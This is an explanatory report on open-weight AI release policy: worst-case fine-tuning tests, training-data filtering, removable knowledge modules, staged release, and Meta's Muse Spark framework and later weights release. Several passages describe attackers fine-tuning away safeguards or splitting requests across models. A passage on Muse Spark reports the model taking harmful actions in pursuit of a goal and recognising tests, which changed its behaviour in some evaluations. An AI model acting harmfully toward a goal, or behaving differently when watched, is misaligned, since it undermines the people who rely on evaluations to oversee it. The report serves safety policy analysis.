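The software around a model is the most obvious thing to improve. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from losing track of a long task, and other researchers have raised models' scores with programs that record progress and divide the work among several copies. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools. They tried a few additional techniques, none of which added more than four percentage points, but they acknowledge that more elaborate software might do better. One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt was to use stronger software in all of its tests. The company expected little extra gain, which may have been right in 2025 but may not hold for later tools.

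Better fine-tuning could matter as much. For instance, OpenAI's training data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and someone who had collected such examples might get further. The researchers' extra training also left out the documents about weapons that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data, and they think including them might have raised the scores. Casper and colleagues point to models that improved well beyond their advertised ability after training on only a few examples, and note that researchers poorly understand this hidden potential in open models.

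Attackers can also combine models, using a stronger closed model for the parts of a task that look harmless on their own and an unrestricted open model for the parts the closed one refuses. OpenAI's o3 comparison was partly meant to show what someone could achieve by splitting up requests in this way, but the study tested each model separately. A developer can therefore show that its model is weaker than o3 without showing what an attacker could do with both.

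Developers have no agreed procedure even for fine-tuning. Results depend on the training data, the settings and the amount of computing, and a safeguard that survives one kind of alteration can fail under another. Most researchers test only fine-tuning, although there are other ways to change a model. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. A shared threshold is also harder to apply without a common procedure.

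These gaps matter more because the release of an open model can't be undone. If the developer discovers a problem later, it can correct its published report, warn people and withhold the next model, but it cannot recall the weights. The August 2025 test result for gpt-oss therefore has to hold for as long as anyone uses the model, including with tools developed later.

For this reason, an open developer should probably want a model to test well below a threshold, not just under it. Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Retesting old open models each year with current tools would show developers how much the original tests had underestimated those models, and help them set the next margin.

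### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer whose model is likely to cross a threshold can also try to build a less dangerous one. Filtering the training data is more promising than removing knowledge after training, which has a poor record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current removal methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

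*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers, mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed everything flagged, a little over 8% of the main training text. In another, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

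On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than an ordinary model. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text defeated one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

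O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about this result because the hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can manage that can probably run it for longer. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and its creators had spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Material about real weapons might be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

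The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, even though they had never learned the material. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped them from using the passages. But neither it nor any other defence the researchers tried worked when they also fine-tuned the model.

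How much this matters depends on what the attacker has to supply. Someone who can already find the right scientific paper may gain little from a model that summarises it. But experts search better than novices, and an AI system that can find and choose papers and connect their findings would do much more than summarise. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool can match one that has both. That is probably the most important missing experiment for a threshold based on help to novices.

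It is also uncertain whether filtering works as well in large models. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. This does not contradict the result from *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing every flagged document, but it shows that a developer cannot assume its filter has worked. According to Casper and colleagues, developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

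O'Brien and colleagues' models were far less capable than leading ones, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts. Thinking Machines is more hopeful about biology than about some other fields. It hypothesizes that much of biology consists of particular experimental findings that a model can't work out by reasoning alone. This may not hold for hacking, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

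### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model, which lacks the removed knowledge no matter who uses it. A vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology would require a second model, and training two leading models is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a technology company that did the project with Anthropic.

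In one method, developers add a module, a small group of extra neurons, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text works as usual. When the model trains on virology, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but the training mostly changes the weights in the virology module. The virology knowledge therefore collects there, and deleting the module removes most of it. With four modules, each present or absent, a single training run gives 16 possible versions.

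An open developer could use this to sell access to the full model and publish a version without the sensitive modules. Deleting the modules would be much more dependable than asking users to leave them switched off, because the published files would not contain them. AE Studio reports that Dario Amodei cited the work in July 2026 as a promising way to make open weights safer.

In the most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, along with small amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's module removed knowledge of that subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well, with little effect on general performance. A method for removing knowledge after training did much worse,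 and fine-tuning restored almost all of what it had hidden.

Modules may even work better than filtering when training data is poorly labeled. The researchers removed the labels from half the text, so a filter would have missed much of the sensitive material. The modular model still routed most of that material to the right module, and it lost more of the sensitive ability than a filtered model did. This could be valuable for internet-scale data, where no one can label every document.

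The method also worked at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the complete and reduced models widened with size. But Roland and colleagues measured that gap by how much computing the complete model had needed to reach the same performance. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so a reduced version of a very large model could perform far worse than the complete version and still exceed the threshold.

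Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists further reasons for caution. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help with a real task. Nobody has tried the method on a leading model, and Anthropic has not used it in Claude. Some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The largest model in the experiments was about 200 times smaller than Inkling.

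A developer who published a model with its modules deleted, or one trained on filtered data, would still need to run worst-case fine-tuning on it. Testers would have to try to teach the model the missing subject and also give it a search tool and a library of scientific papers, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

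## Limits set by readiness: opening a model in stages

Worst-case fine-tuning shows a developer how dangerous its model could become, but how much damage the model would do also depends on how well people have prepared for it. A developer with a readiness limit withholds the weights until defences are ready. In the meantime, it usually lets selected people use the model to build those defences, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

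A model that fails a readiness limit in July can pass it in December with the same weights if defenders have made the model less dangerous by then. Marginal-risk limits also loosen over time, but they do so because rivals have released dangerous models.

### Solaiman's gradient

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published four versions over nine months, smallest first, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, then turned the choice between open and closed into a range, based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The range has six levels:

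1. Fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. Gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted access through a website or app.
4. Access through an API, which allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning.
5. Downloadable weights.
6. Fully open, with the training data, code and other components included.

Staged release is one of the six levels in Solaiman's scheme, whereas later proposals mostly use the other levels as the stages. The pauses between stages are meant in both cases to give people time to watch for malicious use and study harms. Solaiman found no standard length for these pauses and thought serious research could take weeks, months or even years.

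A leak may cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days. Limiting downloads to approved users doesn't reliably prevent leaks either, because researchers share files with colleagues, though Solaiman thinks requiring approval is still somewhat of a barrier. The safest approach is therefore to keep the weights on the developer's own machines until the last step.

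Even the last step doesn't give everyone access at once. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, since users also need the computing power to run it and the skill to use it. Defenders may have longer to prepare for a very large model than for one that runs on a laptop.

### The Thinking Machines policy

Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026, the day after it released Inkling-Small. The company calls safe open models public goods and worries that without them expertise will collect in a few laboratories. But it also asks whether society would be safer if everyone had a model with superhuman hacking skills, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe. Its rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, based on evidence about both the model and how ready people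 and organisations are to cope with it.

| Stage | Who gets access | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early use through an API | Vetted defenders | To find weaknesses, repair systems and anticipate misuse |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | To build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | To study how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
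| Monitored general access | The public | To see how people misuse the model while the company can still intervene |
| Open weights | Anyone | To run, inspect and change the model independently |

Thinking Machines models the early stage on responsible disclosure, the custom of telling a vendor privately about a software flaw and allowing time to fix it. Anthropic's limited launch of Claude Mythos, called Project Glasswing, served the same purpose. For the fine-tuning stage, Thinking Machines cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. The team fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The case for letting researchers study a model's internals rests on past discoveries that required open weights, such as the finding that refusals are shallow and depend largely on the first few words of an answer.

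Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary API access, but less than open weights, because the developer still controls the model. Thinking Machines believes this stage provides most of the benefits of openness. It does let users customize the model, but it doesn't give them the same privacy or let them keep an unchanged copy for later research. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial reason to prolong this stage.

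Thinking Machines does not promise that a model will reach the last stage. A model might stay at monitored access indefinitely, or move on once defences improve. But the policy leaves open what evidence would justify each step, how much uncertainty is acceptable, what should pause progress and how to measure readiness. The company said it would cover evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions in a more detailed framework, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Until it does, outsiders can check whether the company used stages, but they can't check whether it had good reasons for moving between them.

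### An easy first case

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a launch under this policy on 5 November. Anyone could use or fine-tune the 594-billion-parameter model through Tinker. The company kept the weights closed but intended to publish them the following week, after outside testers had finished. Until then, customers could not download even the versions they had fine-tuned.

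A week is enough time to complete some tests, but hardly enough for defenders to repair much software. In this case they probably had little new to prepare for, because Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since the summer, beat Inkling 2 Small on three of the six coding tests in the company's comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) calculated that publication would make Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring open model from outside China, though still behind Chinese open models.

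Announcing a date before the tests were over also fits poorly with the idea that each step should wait for evidence. The stakes were low this time but may soon rise. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' combined index of tests, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, whose weights were only three months old.

### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

Thinking Machines describes a path for a single model, while *Beyond the Binary* sorts models by how dangerous they are. Three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels wrote the paper in July 2025 and reposted it in February 2026. It describes four levels of access but doesn't number them.

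| Access | Which models | What has to be in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open download | Most models | A risk assessment that meets current standards |
| Download for credentialed researchers | Models above a danger threshold that offer clear scientific benefit | Checks on each user, and security against leaks |
| Use in a sandbox, without access to the weights | Models that researchers can study without holding a copy | A controlled environment run by the provider |
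| No release | Models that nobody can release safely | No safe tier is available |

*Beyond the Binary* leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes. It recommends that they use safety cases, in which a developer makes a precise safety claim, presents evidence and explains why it supports the claim. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that the evidence should be stronger the more advanced the model is. Neither document specifies how much evidence each level requires, so the tiers have much the same gap as the Thinking Machines policy. The important difference is that public institutes would fill it, whereas Thinking Machines plans to write its own rules.

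Downloads for credentialed researchers are the weakest part of the scheme. They follow the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who wants the data and how they will protect it. But one leaked copy of a model's weights would give everyone the dangerous ability the checks were meant to contain. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked from a similar programme in 2023. A sandbox is safer for any model that is truly above a threshold, though it lets researchers do less with the model.

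### Who counts as a defender

Vetting gives a company power over who can protect themselves. A large bank can easily prove it is a legitimate defender, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies may have no institution to vouch for them. This was Sanfilippo's complaint about how vetting affects open-source maintainers. Solaiman likewise warns that limiting access leaves critical decisions with the model's developer, contributing to the concentration of power that many supporters of openness want to prevent.

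The problem is worse across borders, because people can download open weights in any country. The defenders who need a head start are therefore everywhere, while a company's trusted partners are likely to be organisations it already knows. *Beyond the Binary* suggests pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies, which know more about real threats. But those agencies would be poor judges of defenders abroad, and some also conduct cyberattacks.

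A fairer system would vet people by what they are responsible for. Anyone who maintains widely used software could qualify by proving they control its code. The developer would publish the criteria and let an outside body hear appeals. Vetting would still be slow and sometimes admit the wrong person, but fewer defenders would need to know someone at the company to get access.

### What a delay buys when rivals are close

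The Effective Altruism Forum post *staged release*, which is about closed models, argues that staging is unnecessary if developers assess risks well, leave a margin for error and catch misuse, but becomes more important when they do these things badly. With open weights, staging would be useful even if the developer's tests were perfect, because the developer can't catch misuse after publication and defenders still need time to act on the test results.

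A developer only partly controls how long a delay protects people. Suppose it leads other open developers by three months and withholds its weights for six. Defenders get three months before another developer publishes a comparable model. For the remaining three months, the delay protects people only if that model is not a close substitute.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks of gpt-oss's release and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI's delay still improved what people knew about gpt-oss, but a much longer one would have done little to keep similarly capable models from becoming available.

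Open models trail closed ones by half a year in cybersecurity, so defenders with good access to closed models have already had months to prepare when an open developer reaches the same level. Early access to the open model mostly helps defenders whom the closed companies turned away, or who can't send their code to an outside service. For an open developer in second or third place, a short delay to give these defenders early access is probably more useful than a long one meant for everybody.

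A developer with the leading model has a stronger case for waiting, because publishing first ends the head start for all defenders, including those who haven't begun preparing. But Thinking Machines also acknowledges a reason to move quickly, since models improve so fast that slow stages would leave defenders learning from an outdated one.

### How to tell when the world is ready

Readiness is easiest to measure for software. Suppose defenders use early access to find 1,000 serious flaws, vendors repair 900 of them, and 80% of affected users install each repair. If every flaw affects the same number of people, the repairs remove 72% of the exposure. A developer that counted repairs without checking how many users installed them would overestimate the reduction at 90%.

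That difference matters because a repair can show attackers where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. A developer should therefore count installed updates. The developer could also rerun the model's earlier attacks on systems as people use them, and announce in advance what share must fail before it publishes the weights. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and the model could still find new flaws, but others could check whether the developer had kept its word.

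Biological vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software can. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening of DNA orders, and officials could test the screening by placing disguised orders and counting how many get through. The Centre for Future Generations also suggests guarding specialised datasets, which are often harder to obtain than the models that people would fine-tune on them. These measures depend on suppliers, laboratories and governments in many countries, so they could take years, and a readiness limit on biological risk might hold back a model for its whole useful life.

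Developers can also try to make a model more useful for defence than for attack. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits and suggests testing whether fine-tuning can improve skills such as detecting attacks and hardening systems while adding little to skills such as evading detection. If that worked, a developer could publish the model earlier. Attackers could still fine-tune it for attack, so testers would have to check how much effort that took.

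### "Not yet" and "no"

A developer that supports openness on principle has good reasons to delay a model's release rather than refuse it. Delay lets the developer keep its commitment to openness without deciding that some abilities should belong permanently to a few companies. Delay may also protect openness. Özcan and colleagues warn that one serious misuse could end open release, and the Centre for Future Generations compares this to how nuclear accidents changed public acceptance and regulation of nuclear power for decades.

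Advocates of unconditional openness would find even a delay hard to accept. Giving vetted defenders access first deliberately creates the gap in power that Howard fears, though only temporarily. His objection is weaker against a six-week delay than against an indefinite one.

An open-ended delay can also become an unannounced refusal. The company keeps selling access while the model ages, and by the time it releases the weights, few people want them. *Beyond the Binary* is more candid about this possibility, accepting that some models may never fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It would prefer that several governments support any decision to withhold a model on those grounds.

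To keep a delay from becoming permanent, a developer could name the condition for release, a date for reviewing it and someone outside the company to confirm the result. It would also have to say what happens if the evidence is still unclear on that date. If it would release the weights anyway, it has promised only a waiting period. A developer that would keep them closed should at least publish what is missing, so that defenders know what to work on and customers can judge whether safety is still the reason. When Meta delayed releasing the weights of its Muse Spark model, people outside the company faced the question of whether safety was still the reason.

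## Meta's stated limit and what happened when a model reached it

Meta's Muse Spark model is the best available test of whether a stated limit changes what a company does. Meta had published its Llama models for years, and Mark Zuckerberg was the best-known advocate of open release, but he had already said that the company might withhold a model. In April 2026 Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it did not release the weights. In October it published the weights of a later version.

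### From a remark to a written limit

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was inclined to keep publishing models, but that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. He gave no threshold for such a change and said such things were hard to predict.

Three months later, in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he gave a commercial reason for openness alongside the principled ones. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them did not reduce its revenue as it would a closed developer's. This reason would no longer apply once Meta started selling access.

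In February 2025 Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, as it had promised in the 2024 Seoul commitments on AI safety. The framework sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would release a moderate-risk model, hold back a high-risk one until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and stop developing a critical-risk one.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg sounded more reserved. In a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta no longer planned to publish its most advanced models, as it had with Llama. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk about eight months later, so the company was moving away from publishing everything before it had that reason.

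### The rules of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document on 7 April 2026. It keeps the three levels but changes the criteria for each and what Meta does when a model meets them.

| Level | Which models | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | Models that could not substantially contribute to any catastrophic scenario | Release | Deploy |
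| High | Models whose deployment could substantially contribute to one | Do not release | Deploy only once tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Models that could contribute while Meta is still developing them, or that would uniquely enable a scenario with no way to reduce the risk in the planned setting | Stop | Continue only with such safeguards |

Under the 2026 definitions in the second column, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, and "uniquely enables" it if it is an essential controlling factor. The main standard in 2025 was "uniquely enables", which is stricter, so the new framework should cover more models.

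Meta softened its responses to high and critical risk. The change for high-risk models is mostly in the wording, because Meta could already release such a model after reducing the risk. The change at the critical level matters more, because Meta had said it would stop and now it may continue if it judges that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

Meta announced the new framework on 8 April, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with its safety work on Muse Spark. It had therefore rewritten its limit just as it was assessing a model that would reach it. The new wording did not obviously favour Muse Spark, but changing the rules at that moment makes it harder for outsiders to trust the assessment.

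Meta also makes the judgement itself. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and the head of the laboratory that builds the models, assigns the rating with the director of alignment and risk. Either of them can approve a release.

### Which catastrophes count, and compared with what

The framework covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Within these fields, an outcome has to meet four criteria:

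- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools other than general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

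Meta lists three outcomes for chemical and biological weapons. The first is that known, medium-impact weapons spread to small groups with low or moderate skill. The second is that skilled and well-resourced groups make weapons as harmful as the worst known agents. The third is that such groups develop biological weapons with new properties.

The "net new" criterion could protect against the moving baseline, because its comparison excludes general-purpose AI. Suppose a small group could not make a certain chemical weapon with textbooks and a search engine, but could with a rival's open-weight model. That outcome would stay on Meta's list. Even Kimi K3 could not remove an outcome from the list, however much it helped attackers.

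But the criterion, which has a fixed baseline, only determines which outcomes Meta worries about. The baseline for measuring how much a model contributes to one of those outcomes can change as other models are released. Meta may measure this with an uplift study, in which it defines the control group as people with textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If the control group used Kimi K3, an equally helpful Meta model would show no uplift. Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and considers test results and incidents from other models when it assesses the remaining risk.

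### What the framework requires of an open model

Meta rates a model partly by how people will get access to it, so a model that passes as a closed service can fail as a download. Meta set no separate threshold for open weights.

Meta promises two extra steps when it considers publishing a model's weights. Its testers will carry out worst-case fine-tuning, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They will also assess whether the safeguards withstand attackers who can retrain the model, whereas for a closed model they need only consider attackers who send it requests.

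If Meta took the second step seriously, it would have to withhold almost any high-risk model from open release unless it had successfully filtered the dangerous material out of the model's training data.

Meta's example of an acceptable result is much easier to meet. It uses BioTIER, a test by SecureBio of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. A high-risk model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to get past its refusals. So a model could pass while giving dangerous answers to up to 60% of the requests that use these tricks. This may be tolerable for a closed service that can ban users who keep trying.

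An open-weight model's test results can depend on which version the testers measure. The released version might comfortably pass the 80% and 40% tests but fail both after an attacker spends an afternoon fine-tuning it. Meta's general rule about attackers who can retrain a model implies that the result after fine-tuning should decide, but the BioTIER example leaves open which version to test.

### Muse Spark reaches the limit

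Meta launched Muse Spark as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. It rated the risks of hacking and loss of control moderate or lower even before safeguards.

Meta gave Muse Spark the high rating as a precaution, because the model scored too well on tests for Meta to rule out that it would help someone carry out an attack. The most relevant tests covered bottlenecks, the difficult steps that now hold attackers back. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models.

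| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One open model therefore already matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three tests. A company that considered only marginal risk could fairly have argued for publishing Muse Spark in April, at least on biological grounds. Meta did not publish it, which suggests that the company considered more than how its model compared with the best open model available.

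Muse Spark was much weaker at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in CyBench, a common test, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the ten multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. In loss of control, Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of whether models take harmful actions in pursuit of a goal, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score on this test once a model reaches certain abilities. Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta followed this up and found that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

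Meta used three safeguards to reduce the chemical and biological risk. It made the assistant refuse dangerous requests, detected and deterred people who kept making them, and monitored long-term behaviour to identify possible attackers. The deployed assistant then refused or safely answered 98.0% of the BioTIER requests, above Meta's required 80%.

Two of these three safeguards work only while Meta runs the model, and anyone with the weights could train away the third. Publishing the weights of Muse Spark would have given the public the version that Meta had rated high-risk, so under its own rules Meta was right to withhold them.

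The report, however, cleared the model for use in the Meta AI assistant and did not find it unfit for download. That judgement came from Wang, who in May called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing".

It is less clear whether the limit changed the outcome. Zuckerberg had signalled the year before that Meta would publish less, so the company may have already intended to keep its best model, and the high rating would then have given it a respectable reason. In its favour, Meta published test results that outsiders could compare with other companies' figures, and it also refused to provide the dangerous help through its own service. It would have had little reason to refuse that help if safety were only an excuse for closing the model.

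### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg set out his current view in *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things, and that the safe arrangement is for many people and institutions to have powerful AI and keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems.

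The argument is close to Howard's, but Zuckerberg mostly wants to give people access to AI, and a free app does that without giving them the weights. He describes laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves as the most dangerous scenario, and Meta can avoid that while selling access to a closed model. Howard would object that the balance of power then depends on Meta's continued generosity. Zuckerberg proposes a private mode in which Meta could not see people's data. This addresses surveillance, but Meta would still control the model.

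Zuckerberg is less convincing on biological weapons. His analogy with equally skilled lawyers, who cancel each other out, doesn't hold here because a vaccine-design tool can't undo an infection that has already spread. He admits that this risk calls for humility because there are few precedents. He wants governments to control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and laboratories to keep reducing the risk from their models. If harmful examples began to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". This is much closer to waiting for demonstrated harm than to Meta's own framework, under which the company holds a model back based on test results.

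Zuckerberg thinks that delaying an American release by even a month could make the country lose its lead, but he accepts that taking longer may be safer when American labs are more than a few months ahead. He would give the government copies of new models during training, so that officials could start repairing critical systems before the public had access. This is a weak sort of readiness limit, because the release would usually go ahead whether or not the repairs were finished.

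The essay commits Meta to having independent board members approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This is an improvement on leaving the decision to Wang and a colleague, although Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company. He also announced that Meta would soon resume publishing some models, "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". That reason concerns the reorganised laboratory's readiness to release models, not whether the models had become safer or the world better prepared for them.

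### The weights come out

That month Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.

By then Meta had newer models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October, three days before the open release. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its programming tool, Muse Code.

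| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no stated plan |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Open, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many parameters, so it is not a close substitute for someone who wants to run a model at home. Others have converted Muse Spark Open's files for different software, as Unsloth did in *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

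Meta gave two safety reasons for the release. It had given the model extra safety training after its main training, because open weights "carry their own considerations", and it reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. It had also evaluated the model under its framework, and said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

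A model can meet the release thresholds either because it is moderate-risk to begin with or because safeguards bring a high risk down. Meta did not specify in its announcement which applied to Muse Spark Open, so it is unclear whether the company found the model less dangerous than the original Muse Spark or trusted safeguards that users can alter.

Meta had also renamed its policy again, to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the test that Muse Spark Open passed in October may differ from the one Meta published in April. Because Meta released the weights before the full report, outside researchers could criticise the evidence only after the release could no longer be undone. In the April framework, Meta had promised only to publish such reports "in a timely manner", which is adequate for a closed model but not for open weights.

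### Why release became acceptable

Muse Spark Open is puzzling because it is a successor to the model Meta would not publish. Meta described version 1.1 as "a significant upgrade" in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and version 1.2 followed. Unless Meta deliberately removed knowledge of biology and chemistry, the later model probably has at least as much of it as the original.

Meta's own explanation is that the weights have better safeguards. If that means only more training to refuse, it is the weakest explanation, because fine-tuning can undo such training. It would be much stronger if Meta had done the worst-case fine-tuning it promised for open models and found that Muse Spark Open still fell below the "high" level. That may have happened, but the announcement mentions no such test.

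A related possibility is that Meta learned more about the risk. It had rated Muse Spark high because it could not rule out serious help, and six months is long enough to run better studies. If those studies showed that people did no better with the model than without it, Meta could justifiably lower the rating without changing the model. This would be the most reassuring explanation and the easiest to demonstrate, since Meta would only have to publish the studies.

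The baseline had certainly moved by October. Moonshot had published Kimi K3, and Meta advertised Muse Spark Open only as the most capable open model from the United States. In April, Muse Spark had a clear lead over the open models only on the chemical test. One strong release from another company could have erased that lead, and the framework lets Meta include existing AI models in its comparisons. But Meta did not give this as a reason. If this was the real reason, Meta replaced a limit based on capability with one based on marginal risk without telling anyone.

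Meta also has a financial reason to withhold its best models. It now sells access to them, so Zuckerberg's commercial argument of 2024 no longer applies. He writes in the August essay that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believed this would keep each model closed while it was ahead and publish it once something better was on sale. The release of version 1.2 fits that pattern, since Meta published it after version 1.3 and Muse Wonder had both come out. The licence lets many developers use version 1.2 for free but includes some commercial terms, so Meta has kept part of the revenue.

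Wang's comments in October fit this account. Citing Bloomberg, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. A rule against publishing the most advanced model depends on what else Meta has built, not on how dangerous the model is. Under such a rule, Meta would withhold a harmless model if it was the company's most advanced, and could release a dangerous one after building a more advanced one.

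Wang also expects open models to dominate the industry and wants that work to be centred in the United States. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that. So Meta had a strategic reason to publish a strong model in the autumn of 2026, when the best open models were Chinese.

Kitson suggests another incentive, the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. This probably explains little, because the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, and a licence with commercial restrictions is a poor fit for the exemption.

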